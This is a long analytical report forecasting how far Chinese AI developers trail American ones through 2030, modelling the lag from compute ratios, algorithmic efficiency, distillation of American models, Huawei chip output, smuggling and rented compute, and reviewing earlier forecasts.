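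China's industry that supplies expert data and reinforcement-learning problems is relatively underdeveloped, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Chinese developers can make up for this by copying a stronger model's answers.

### Do both sides use the same methods?

The formula assumes that both sides have equally efficient methods at any given time. If American developers had secret methods that were twice as efficient, a sixteenfold advantage in compute would work like a 32-fold one, and with e = 10 the lag would rise from 8.5 to 10.6 months. If Chinese methods were twice as efficient, the lag would fall to 6.4 months.

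Important methods have not stayed secret for long. DeepSeek took only about four months to match OpenAI's o1-preview with R1. It published R1's weights and much of the training method, so developers everywhere could use them. Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025), in *Silent Saboteurs*, expected leading developers elsewhere to adopt DeepSeek's techniques and build larger models with them.

Chinese and American developers borrow from each other. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models. A Chinese advance therefore reduces China's lag most before American developers adopt it. Once both sides use it, the difference in compute matters as much as before.

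Z.ai claims to have made such an advance. According to The Business Times, the company says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter model, GLM-5.4, match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If training compute fell in the same proportion, the design would make up three to four months of lag. This estimate is generous, because the claim comes from the company and a model's total parameter count is a poor guide to its training compute.

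#### Methods that need scale

Some methods help large developers more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 1e15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3e16. If the gain kept growing at that rate, a developer with ten times the compute of another would gain about 2.6 times as much from the switch.

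The study concludes that growing compute may explain most of the progress that earlier researchers credited to time. If so, e is lower than the time trends suggest, because much of the measured gain came from using existing methods at a larger scale. Epoch AI calculates the study's rate as 2.23-fold a year for runs of 1e23 operations. At that value of e, a developer at R = 16 would be almost 14 months behind.

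The experiments give good reason to doubt the highest estimates, but they left out gains from post-training. They also used at most 1e18 operations, about one ten-millionth of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro. DeepSeek-V3 is a counterexample, because its developers made large gains with limited compute.

Small developers also find it harder to discover some methods, because these show their value only in tests that use a lot of compute, as Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* explains. Chinese developers can skip much of this testing while American developers publish or reveal what works. They would lose that advantage if American companies became much more secretive.

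#### Catching up where a developer is weak

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) found that developers' scores improved most from one model to the next in the skills where they had been behind. The strength of the best rival had little estimated effect (−0.078, with a standard error of 0.116), and the true effect could easily be zero.

The result fits diminishing returns better than copying, since a developer that is weak at something can still make the easy improvements. If followers mainly copied leaders, we might expect them to improve faster when a rival is stronger. But the study is observational, so it can't identify the cause. It also covers competition among developers in general, so it is weak evidence of how much Chinese developers copy from American ones.

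### Distillation

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that developers routinely distil their own models, or open models whose licences allow it. The dispute is about Chinese developers using closed American models as teachers without permission.

A teacher model can help at several stages of training. It can write problems and solutions for the student model to imitate, spell out the reasoning behind its answers, remove errors from other training data, and grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a strong model to judge whether the student has correctly rewritten a large program in another language.

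Distillation can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. But those savings apply to abilities the teacher already has, so distillation helps a follower catch up much more than it helps it overtake the leader.

#### What American companies allege

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) alleged much more.

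| Developer | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May–July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May–July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they don't rank the developers correctly. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high.

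OpenAI told the House of Representatives in February that DeepSeek kept trying to distil leading American models (Caixin Global, *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds*, 2026). On 30 September it also accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026), and said it had linked a core part of a campaign that began in July to people associated with the company. The Information later reported that both DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their October models (The Indian Express, *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*).

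Three American security agencies made similar accusations in a joint advisory, calling distillation the "critical core" of Chinese companies' development strategy (SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026)).

Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. It told China's National Business Daily in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against it where it amounted to intellectual property theft, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

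Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't inspect their records. Still, the allegations are detailed, and a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found that distillation from American models had become common in Chinese industry. Chinese developers very likely distil American models on a large scale. Moonshot's claim about its architecture could also be true, because a company can both improve its design and copy a rival's answers.

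#### How much distillation helps

The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the student model improved. To measure that, someone would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS notes that outsiders have neither the models nor the data, and that each run could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models do relatively well at science and programming and worse on abstract puzzles, which is what we would expect if they learned from American models' answers, but may also be because their developers concentrated on the skills that customers pay for.

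CNAS cites an estimate that the first 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. If three companies split those tokens equally, each would have 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek is thought to have used to fine-tune R1 on worked examples. That is a lot of data, though less than the "orders of magnitude" that CNAS claims.

Having Claude write the answers directly saves Chinese developers little compute. At the same number of tokens per exchange, the roughly 190 million exchanges in Anthropic's September report would contain 1.8 to 4.8 trillion tokens. At ChinaTalk's rate of 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, about 1,000 to 2,700 H100e could process that many in three months, less than 0.1% of China's stock. Even if a model as large as Claude needed ten times as much compute, the saving would be small. The answers are valuable for their quality, which a Chinese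 developer's own model could not match on any number of chips.

We can use the formula to guess how much further behind Chinese developers would fall without distillation. Published estimates of e already include some of distillation's effect, because they usually count the compute used to train the student model but not the teacher. If e is 10 with distillation and would be 5 without it, losing distillation would lengthen the lag at R = 16 from 8.5 months to about 10. If distillation instead cuts the compute needed for any known result to a third, losing it would add a little over three months. Both figures for distillation's effect are assumptions, but a loss of two or three months is plausible.

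American developers are unlikely to prevent distillation completely. Anthropic says its new measures have cut the data that rivals harvest by about 90% to 99%. Moonshot has responded by distilling models from Google and Meta, according to a source quoted by The Business Times. Once one Chinese developer has learned from an American model, others can learn from that developer's model.

American companies can defend against distillation more reliably by keeping their best models from the public. Anthropic reports no distillation attempts against its restricted Mythos models. A company loses sales when it withholds a model, so it will probably do so only for models it considers dangerous or especially useful for its own research.

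### Why national totals mislead

R should be based on the compute that each side's best developer can use for training. Comparing national totals can give a very different number.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas, projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. This ratio of about three to one understates the gap in compute because it counts an H20 the same as an H100. Harithas also compares the H100s of five American developers with a Chinese government target and gets a ratio of 30 to one. He counts each H100 as 4 petaFLOPS, a speed it reaches only at 8 bits and in calculations with many zeros. If the Chinese target was set in ordinary 16-bit speeds, the ratio would be about seven to one.

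Harithas himself argues for judging China by whether it can gather enough chips for at least one developer to match the leading American training runs, not by such totals. He thought China could already match clusters of 100,000 chips and might match larger ones later.

Total computing capacity can be a poor guide to AI capability. Blablová and Rahman calculated that the chips Huawei was making in 2025 could together, in theory, perform 1e28 operations a year, enough for 20 training runs of 5e26 operations each. But they doubted that these chips could produce a leading model, because dozens of developers shared them, many of the chips were running models for users, and chip utilization had been low in large Ascend clusters.

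Here is how much concentration could matter. Suppose China has 1.2 million H100e suitable for training and the best-equipped American developer has 2 million.

| How China divides its training compute | Best Chinese developer (H100e) | R | Lag at h = 5, e = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally among ten developers | 120,000 | 17 | 8.6 months |
| Half to one developer | 600,000 | 3.3 | 3.7 months |

Beijing could therefore shorten the lag by almost five months without obtaining another chip. But it would have to take computing power from other large companies, which have their own customers and plans. Many of the best chips are also in foreign data centres that it doesn't control. A national computing network that lets users share distant data centres wouldn't provide the fast links that a large pretraining run needs.

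Concentrating chips in one developer would also mean fewer independent attempts. If the government had given DeepSeek every other developer's chips in the spring of 2026, when DeepSeek had the best Chinese model, there would have been no Kimi K3 that summer. The shorter lag in the table assumes that the chosen developer uses its extra chips well.

American limits on rented compute fall mainly on large clusters, so they make it harder for China to concentrate its compute. Losing those clusters would hurt the best Chinese models more than the clusters' share of China's total compute suggests.

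### Talent and electricity

CNAS lists talent, energy and data as resources that help Chinese developers rival American ones. In the formula, talent mostly affects e. Skilled researchers can reproduce a result from a short description, find ways to save compute that others missed and avoid failed experiments. DeepSeek's record is good evidence that China has such people. But they need chips to test their ideas, so talent can make up for only part of the shortage.

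China's electricity supply helps it use inferior chips. Nvidia's B200 does 2.4 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per unit of energy as Huawei's Ascend 910B, according to Blablová and Rahman's figures. Matching the peak speed of 100,000 H100s would take about 105 megawatts with 910Bs or 44 megawatts with B200s, not counting cooling and other equipment. China can easily supply the extra 61 megawatts for one cluster.

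Cheap power, however, doesn't give Chinese developers the chips they lack. Electricity could matter more as a limit on their American rivals. If those companies couldn't get enough power for their new data centres, their training compute would grow more slowly and R might stop rising.

### How much will compute matter?

Harithas expects compute to decide the race eventually. He thinks China can gather enough chips from various sources for now, but not once a single leading model takes millions of them. Blablová and Rahman also expect China to remain at a substantial disadvantage in scaling for at least the rest of the decade. They expect R in the formula to grow.

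If a chip shortage slows the growth of Chinese training compute, Chinese AI systems will fall behind, but gradually. The lag reaches 15 months after two years if Chinese compute grows half as fast as American compute. That would be a clear American lead, but Chinese developers could still do in 2029 what American developers could do in late 2027. Compute would be decisive only if a lead of a year or so let the leader do something that followers can't undo.

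Others expect better methods to keep the capability gap small. Moonshot and Z.ai argue this about their own designs, and MIRI's high estimates of e support it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a theoretical argument that the gap between expensive and cheap models could even shrink, and notes that this depends on how performance scales with compute.

The simple scaling law shows how that could happen. If one developer always has a tenth of another's compute, its loss is always about 12% higher. The absolute difference shrinks as both losses fall, and is 29% smaller once both developers have increased their compute a thousandfold. But the lag in months stays the same, and customers may care about abilities that keep improving steadily even as the loss falls by smaller and smaller amounts.

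Better methods also help the leaders. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two effects. More developers can reach any given capability, and each developer can do more with the compute it already has, so the largest investors still reach new capabilities first. The first effect matters most to a government worried about when Chinese models will gain a particular dangerous skill, and it usually means a delay of about a year or less. The second matters more to a company competing to have the best model.

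A third view is that compute will matter less for the quality of the best model than for wide use and automated research. The formula supports the part about wide use, because the lag in quality grows only with the logarithm of the compute gap. A developer with a sixteenth of a rival's compute may be only eight months behind in quality, but with equally efficient models it can serve only about a sixteenth as many answers.

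The effect of a compute gap on AI research is less certain. Epoch AI's essay on software progress discusses whether AI systems that do AI research could set off a rapid cycle of improvement. If many gains appear only at large scale, such systems would still need more training compute to make fast progress, and developers with the most chips would benefit most. If better data could drive the cycle instead, a developer with fewer chips might keep up more easily. The essay leans towards the view that compute is a strong limit but treats the evidence as shaky.

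Secrecy could increase the difference. If automated research doubled the efficiency of American methods relative to Chinese ones every year, and American companies kept the improvements to themselves, the lag would grow by about two months a year even if R stayed constant. Chinese developers have stayed close partly because they could learn from what others published and sold. They can learn much less from a company that uses its best models mainly for its own research.

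## Building a forecast to 2030 and revising it

An analyst can turn these estimates into a forecast by starting with the compute Chinese developers have, adding each year's new chips and subtracting the ones that wear out. The next step is to estimate how much of the total one developer could use for a single training run and compare it with what the best-equipped American developer could use. The ratio between the two gives a lag in months.

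The three cases below do this for 2027 and 2028. They are illustrations, and many of the inputs are guesses, but readers can replace any number they disagree with and redo the sums.

- **Closed:** Most remote access ends after February 2027, and only a fifth of CXMT's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) works, as now.
- **Leaky:** Most existing rentals survive, smuggling continues at about its 2024–2025 rate, and CXMT's yield reaches 40% in 2028.
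- **Open:** Beijing lets in Nvidia's H200s, Washington licenses more rentals, and CXMT's yield reaches 70% in 2028, about where SK Hynix is today.

| Millions of H100e | Closed, 2027 | Closed, 2028 | Leaky, 2027 | Leaky, 2028 | Open, 2027 | Open, 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned at start of year | 4.0 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 5.9 |
| Made by Huawei | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
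| Made by other Chinese designers | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Smuggled | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Imported legally | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Retired | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Owned at end of year | 4.8 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Rented at end of year | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| **Total** | **4.9** | **6.0** | **6.0** | **7.9** | **7.4** | **12.2** |
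| Share usable for leading training runs | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 30% | 35% |
| Largest training cluster | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| **Lag in months** | **13** | **14** | **11** | **12** | **10** | **11** |

The leaky case is the closest to a best guess. Chinese companies have a lot of practice at getting foreign chips, and a consultant quoted by the Hindustan Times thinks middlemen may be able to lease computing power for them in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

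### Where the numbers come from

The starting figure of 4.0 million is the earlier estimate of about 5 million H100e minus the 1 million that Chinese companies rent. Huawei's output is the amount that the memory yields allow, plus about 0.4 million H100e a year from chips with ordinary memory. The other Chinese designers make a third as much as Huawei. That is slightly more than their share in ChinaTalk's April count, because Epoch AI expects them to take 35% of CXMT's HBM by 2028, up from 25% in 2026. Smuggling is lower in the open case than in the leaky one, since companies that can buy chips legally have less reason to pay smugglers.

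The forecast uses an assumed retirement rate of 5% of owned chips a year. Chips become too old for leading training runs well before they break. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) finds that recent generations were used to train leading models for about four years. If that pattern holds, the H800s that China bought in 2023 would stop being used for this during 2027, though they could still run models for users.

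The usable share covers chips that are good enough for a leading training run, have fast enough links and aren't busy with other work. It starts at 24%, from the previous section's assumption that 1.2 million of China's 5 million H100e are suitable. ChinaTalk estimated in November that rented clusters supply a third of the compute China can use for its most advanced training, so losing all of them would leave about 0.8 million usable H100e. The closed case's usable share would then be 16% at the end of 2027 if none of the chips added that year are good enough. The closed case uses 15% because some older chips will also drop out. The share rises in 2028 in every case because Chinese developers will probably get better at training on Ascends.

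The rest is arithmetic. Here it is for the leaky case at the end of 2027:

- Usable chips: 6.0 million × 25% = 1.5 million H100e.
- Largest cluster, at a tenth of the usable chips: 150,000 H100e.
- Largest American cluster: 2 million H100e today × 2.6 = 5.2 million.
- Ratio: 5.2 million ÷ 150,000 ≈ 35.
- Lag: ln 35 ÷ ln(5 × 10) ≈ 0.91 years, or 11 months.

The American cluster grows 2.6-fold a year, in line with the world's total compute. The last step uses 5 because the largest training runs grow 5-fold a year. They grow faster than the cluster because developers also run them for longer and give them a bigger share of their chips. Chinese developers can do both too, so the ratio depends only on the number of chips. The same method applied to today's figures gives a lag of just under 9 months, close to the 8 months that tests suggest.

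In the closed case, the largest Chinese cluster at the end of 2027 would have about 74,000 H100e. That is a little less than the 80,000 that DeepSeek plans for Inner Mongolia, so the size is believable. The lag applies to models trained on that cluster, and those models would come out some months later.

### Which inputs matter most

The lag grows in all three cases. Even in the open case, China's compute increases 2.4-fold over two years, while the world's would increase almost sevenfold at its recent rate. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said his company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years, according to the Hindustan Times.

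By the end of 2028, China's lag differs by only about four months between the closed and open cases. That is less than the uncertainty about today's lag, which is somewhere between 5 and 11 months. The cases differ much more in how widely China could use its models. In the open case, it would have twice as much compute and could serve about twice as many answers.

The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time in the leaky case, where the lag at the end of 2028 is 12.4 months and the total is 7.9 million H100e.

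| Input | Range tried | Lag (months) | Total compute (millions of H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of usable chips in the largest cluster | 50% to 5% | 7.5–14.5 | 7.9 |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a known result | 20-fold to 4-fold | 10.5–16.2 | 7.9 |
| Share of chips usable for leading training runs | 40% to 20% | 11.5–13.6 | 7.9 |
| Yearly growth of the largest American cluster | 2-fold to 4-fold | 11.6–13.6 | 7.9 |
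| China's compute today | 8.6 to 3.2 million | 11.3–13.1 | 11.2–6.3 |
| Rented chips in 2028 | 2.5 to 0.1 million | 11.8–12.7 | 9.6–7.2 |
| CXMT's HBM yield in 2028 | 70% to 20% | 12.0–12.7 | 8.9–7.2 |

The lag depends most on how China divides its chips, followed closely by how fast the compute needed to reproduce known results falls. HBM yields, which analysts have studied far more, change the lag by less than a month. Yields matter much more for the number of people China can serve and for the 2030 forecast, since domestic chips should make up most of the stock by then.

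The row for rented chips understates their importance because it keeps the usable share fixed. Rented clusters are among the best that Chinese developers have for training. If losing them cut the usable share to 20%, the lag would be about 14 months.

### A range for 2030

The forecast for 2030 is a range because errors build up over four years. Extending the three cases gives China between 9 and 35 million H100e at the end of that year, with about 16 million in the leaky case.

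The low end is based on Huawei's output growing by about a third a year after 2028. The high end is based on Huawei making 12 million H100e in 2030, the bottom of Epoch AI's optimistic scenario. SMIC would have to make far more logic dies than it does now for Huawei to reach that figure.

The lag in 2030 would be around 15 months in the leaky case, with a plausible range of 7 to 24. This assumes that growth in the largest American cluster slows to twofold a year after 2028, since 2.6-fold growth for four years would require enormous amounts of money and electricity. The lag would be 7 months if China had 35 million H100e and gave half of its usable chips to one developer. It would be 24 months if China had only 9 million and the compute needed to reproduce known results fell only fourfold a year.

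### How earlier forecasts did

The researcher Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents of compute in 2026, excluding rentals, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected legally imported H200s to supply about 60% of this compute and Huawei's domestically made Ascends about 25%. His forecast can be compared with later estimates because a B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 8 bits.

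| New compute in 2026 (H100e) | Grunewald's forecast | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| H200s | 480,000 | almost none |
| Huawei's Ascends | 200,000 | 880,000 |
| Smuggled chips and other sources | 120,000 | about 330,000 |
| Total | 800,000 | about 1.2 million |

The later figures are estimates too. Epoch AI modelled Huawei's output, and the smuggling figure extends the 2024–2025 rate. But the forecast was clearly wrong about the mix, with far too many H200s and far too few Ascends. The two errors partly cancelled out, so the total was still within his range.

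His expectations for the American side were reasonable. About 600,000 H200s reportedly reached Hong Kong, more than the 480,000 he expected China to receive, but Beijing then kept them out. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, an analysis of the Chinese debate, describes a fear that buying H200s would tie China's AI development to a foreign supplier that Washington could cut off at any time. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) cited reports in August that China was about to ease its restrictions, but TrendForce's own checks with suppliers found that deliveries were still highly uncertain. The H200s had still not arrived by December.

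#### SemiAnalysis on Huawei

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend chips that year. Epoch AI's later figure of 800,000 is weak confirmation, because several parts of its model use SemiAnalysis data.

Their outlook for 2026 was much too low. They expected Huawei's output to fall, because Chinese HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. At the top of that range, Huawei would have made about 237,000 H100e. Epoch AI's estimate is 880,000, or 643,000 more, and its breakdown by chip shows where the difference comes from:

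- **Chips with ordinary memory:** 379,000 more than forecast.
- **910Cs with stockpiled foreign HBM:** 340,000 more.
- **950DTs with smuggled HBM:** 40,000 more.
- **Chips with Chinese HBM:** 116,000 fewer.

About half of the difference comes from foreign memory. It would be unfair to blame Patel and colleagues for that half, because they stated that their forecast assumed no smuggling. But they were wrong to dismiss chips with ordinary memory, which account for the other half. They correctly identified the shortage but underestimated how well Huawei would adapt to it.

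#### Other forecasts that were too low

The Institute for Progress predicted in December 2025 that China's output of AI chips would be 1% to 2% of American output in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output alone is nearly 4% of Nvidia's. American output also includes chips from Google, AMD and others. If those chips amount to half of Nvidia's output, Huawei's output is about 2.6% of the American total, and other Chinese designers would bring China's output to more than 3%.

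The Institute also wrote that Huawei didn't plan to match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. Huawei has since moved the 960DT, which matches the H200's 8-bit speed, to early 2027. If Huawei delivers it on time and in large numbers, that will be a second case of underestimating China.

Even figures for past years have gone up. Blablová and Rahman cited reports that Huawei made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024 and was aiming for 400,000 Ascends. Patel and colleagues later put Huawei's 2024 shipments at 507,000.

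The errors in these forecasts are too similar to be entirely due to chance. Forecasters tended to underestimate what Huawei could make, and Grunewald overestimated the chip imports Beijing would allow. A range for Chinese production should therefore extend further above the central estimate than below it. A forecast that assumes America sells three million H200s can't be scored if the sales never happen.

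### Common mistakes

Patel and colleagues calculated that SMIC could soon make more than a million Ascend dies using only a small share of its capacity, and cited this as a reason to reject a reported figure of 200,000 Ascend chips. But each 910C chip needs two dies, so a million dies make at most 500,000 chips, and only if Huawei has enough memory and loses none in packaging. Their conclusion was probably right, but they needed to account for these limits before comparing the number of dies with the number of chips.

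Mixing number formats can distort comparisons between compute estimates. The Institute for Progress estimated that, without chip exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much new compute as China in 2026. The lower figure uses the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the higher one uses their 4-bit speed. The Institute labels both clearly, but someone who compared its 8-bit figure of 21 with a 4-bit figure of 49 from a later report would think the American lead had more than doubled when nothing had changed.

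One forecasting mistake is to treat a company's roadmap as its output. *Escape Velocity*, from the market research firm Futurum, states that CXMT is shipping memory equivalent to HBM3E in 2026 and puts China one generation behind. The October Reuters report described only samples and plans for limited production. Samples, limited production and mass production can be years apart. The same mistake is easy to make with the Ascend 960DT. TecnoAndroid reports that some analysts already expect it to generate more than 17,000 tokens per second, which is roughly the 950DT's speed scaled up for the new chip's planned memory bandwidth.

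Running a finished model on Chinese chips is sometimes confused with training one on them. After DeepSeek released its inference code for Ascends in December, a commentator quoted in Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* called the release an example of training Chinese models on Chinese chips. The release showed only that DeepSeek could use Ascends to serve a finished model to users.

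#### Market share is not compute

TrendForce forecasts that Chinese companies will have almost 90% of China's market for high-end AI chips in 2026. The bank UBS forecasts that they will have almost 90% of the market for AI processors in general in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. If both forecasts covered the same market, the Chinese share would more than double in one year and then stay flat for two. American and Chinese rules keep out foreign high-end chips in particular, so it makes sense that Chinese companies would dominate that part of the market first.

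Neither forecast measures how much computing power China will have. In the closed case above, Chinese companies supply 90% of the compute that China adds to its own stock in 2027. In the open case they supply only 62%, although they make more chips and China ends the year with 50% more compute than in the closed case.

Revenue is only a slightly better measure of compute than the number of chips. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow by 60% in 2026, from $7.5 billion to $12 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). The number of chips it makes should rise by almost 90%, but their total compute by only about 55%, since half of the new chips are the weaker 950PRs. Revenue growth happens to match compute growth fairly well this year, but it won't if Huawei's recent price increases last.

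### What would change the forecast

A forecaster should use news to revise the input it concerns, then recalculate the lag from the inputs. This helps avoid counting the same news twice. For example, several outlets reported in early November that DeepSeek would train V5 on Ascend chips, but TechNode traces the story to a single report in STAR Market Daily.

The table gives the effect of some likely news on the leaky case's lag of 12.4 months at the end of 2028.

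| What to watch | When | Good news for Chinese developers | Bad news for Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for rented chips | from 17 February 2027 | Rentals grow to 2.5 million H100e: about 1 month less | Nearly all rentals end: 1.5 months more |
| Chips used to train DeepSeek V5 | during 2027 | Mostly Ascends: about 1 month less | Mostly Nvidia: about 1 month more |
| H200s in Hong Kong | any time | Beijing admits all 600,000: under 1 month less | No change |
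| CXMT's HBM yield | through 2028 | 70%: under half a month less | Still 20%: under half a month more |

BIS may not publish its licence decisions, so the best evidence of them will be how data centre operators behave after 17 February. If operators in Johor start advertising large amounts of free capacity, their Chinese tenants have probably left. The effect on new models should come later. The Hindustan Times reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips, which would make losing rented capacity less damaging for them, but not for Moonshot or Z.ai.

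If DeepSeek starts training V5 on the 950DT by the end of 2026, as in the plan relayed by Exame, it could have the model by summer 2027. The usable share should rise from 30% to 40% only if there is a statement that DeepSeek did most of the pretraining on Ascends. If DeepSeek turns out to have pretrained V5 on Nvidia chips, 20% would be more reasonable.

Patel and colleagues predicted in 2025 that Beijing would stop discouraging purchases of Nvidia's chips as soon as Huawei ran out of HBM. Epoch AI expects Huawei's stockpile to be gone by the end of 2026, so the prediction can be checked in 2027. If Huawei is visibly short of HBM by that summer and Nvidia's H200s are still in Hong Kong, Beijing cares more about independence than Patel and colleagues thought, and the open case becomes much less likely.

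Anonymous reports of CXMT's HBM yield are hard to check and may describe only one stage of production. CXMT's accounts would be better evidence. Tom's Hardware points out that the company's prospectus lists no HBM project, so the first significant HBM revenue in a quarterly report would be a real change. If the yield is still around 20% at the end of 2027, Huawei's 2028 output should be closer to 0.9 million H100e than to 1.4 million.

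**Ascend 960 shipments.** A launch event in the first quarter of 2027 should not change the forecast, but large deliveries of the 960DT should, because they would show how much memory Huawei can get. Each 960DT has 288 gigabytes, so 100,000 of them would need about 29 million gigabytes, roughly what Huawei got from Chinese suppliers in 2026. If Huawei delivers several hundred thousand in 2027, either CXMT is doing much better than reported or Huawei has another source, and the forecast for Huawei's output should go up in every case. If the chip hasn't reached customers by the autumn, the dates for the 970 and 980 are less reliable too.

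If Moonshot releases Kimi K4 in January 2027, as its usual schedule suggests, we will learn little about the rule on rented chips, because Moonshot would have trained the model before the February deadline. If K4 still isn't out by July, that would support the closed case, though a single company's delay could have other causes. If K4 is on time, K5's release date will be more informative than K4's.

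In June 2026 Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable, then the best American model, in early 2027. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, replied that it wouldn't take that long. If the lag is eight months, the match would come in February 2027. If independent testers using private questions find no Chinese model at that level by the end of May, the lag will already be more than 11 months, longer than any of today's plausible estimates. The forecast should then start from a longer lag, which would change its predictions for every later year.

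If Congress passes the **MATCH Act** with the annual defence bill in December, the figures for 2027 and 2028 should hardly change. The estimates for 2029 and 2030 should fall, especially if the act stops ASML from servicing Chinese machines. In the earlier example, poorer maintenance cut the number of working dies per wafer by 40%. A loss that large would make the top of the 2030 range very hard to reach, because Huawei would need about two-thirds more wafers to make the same number of chips.
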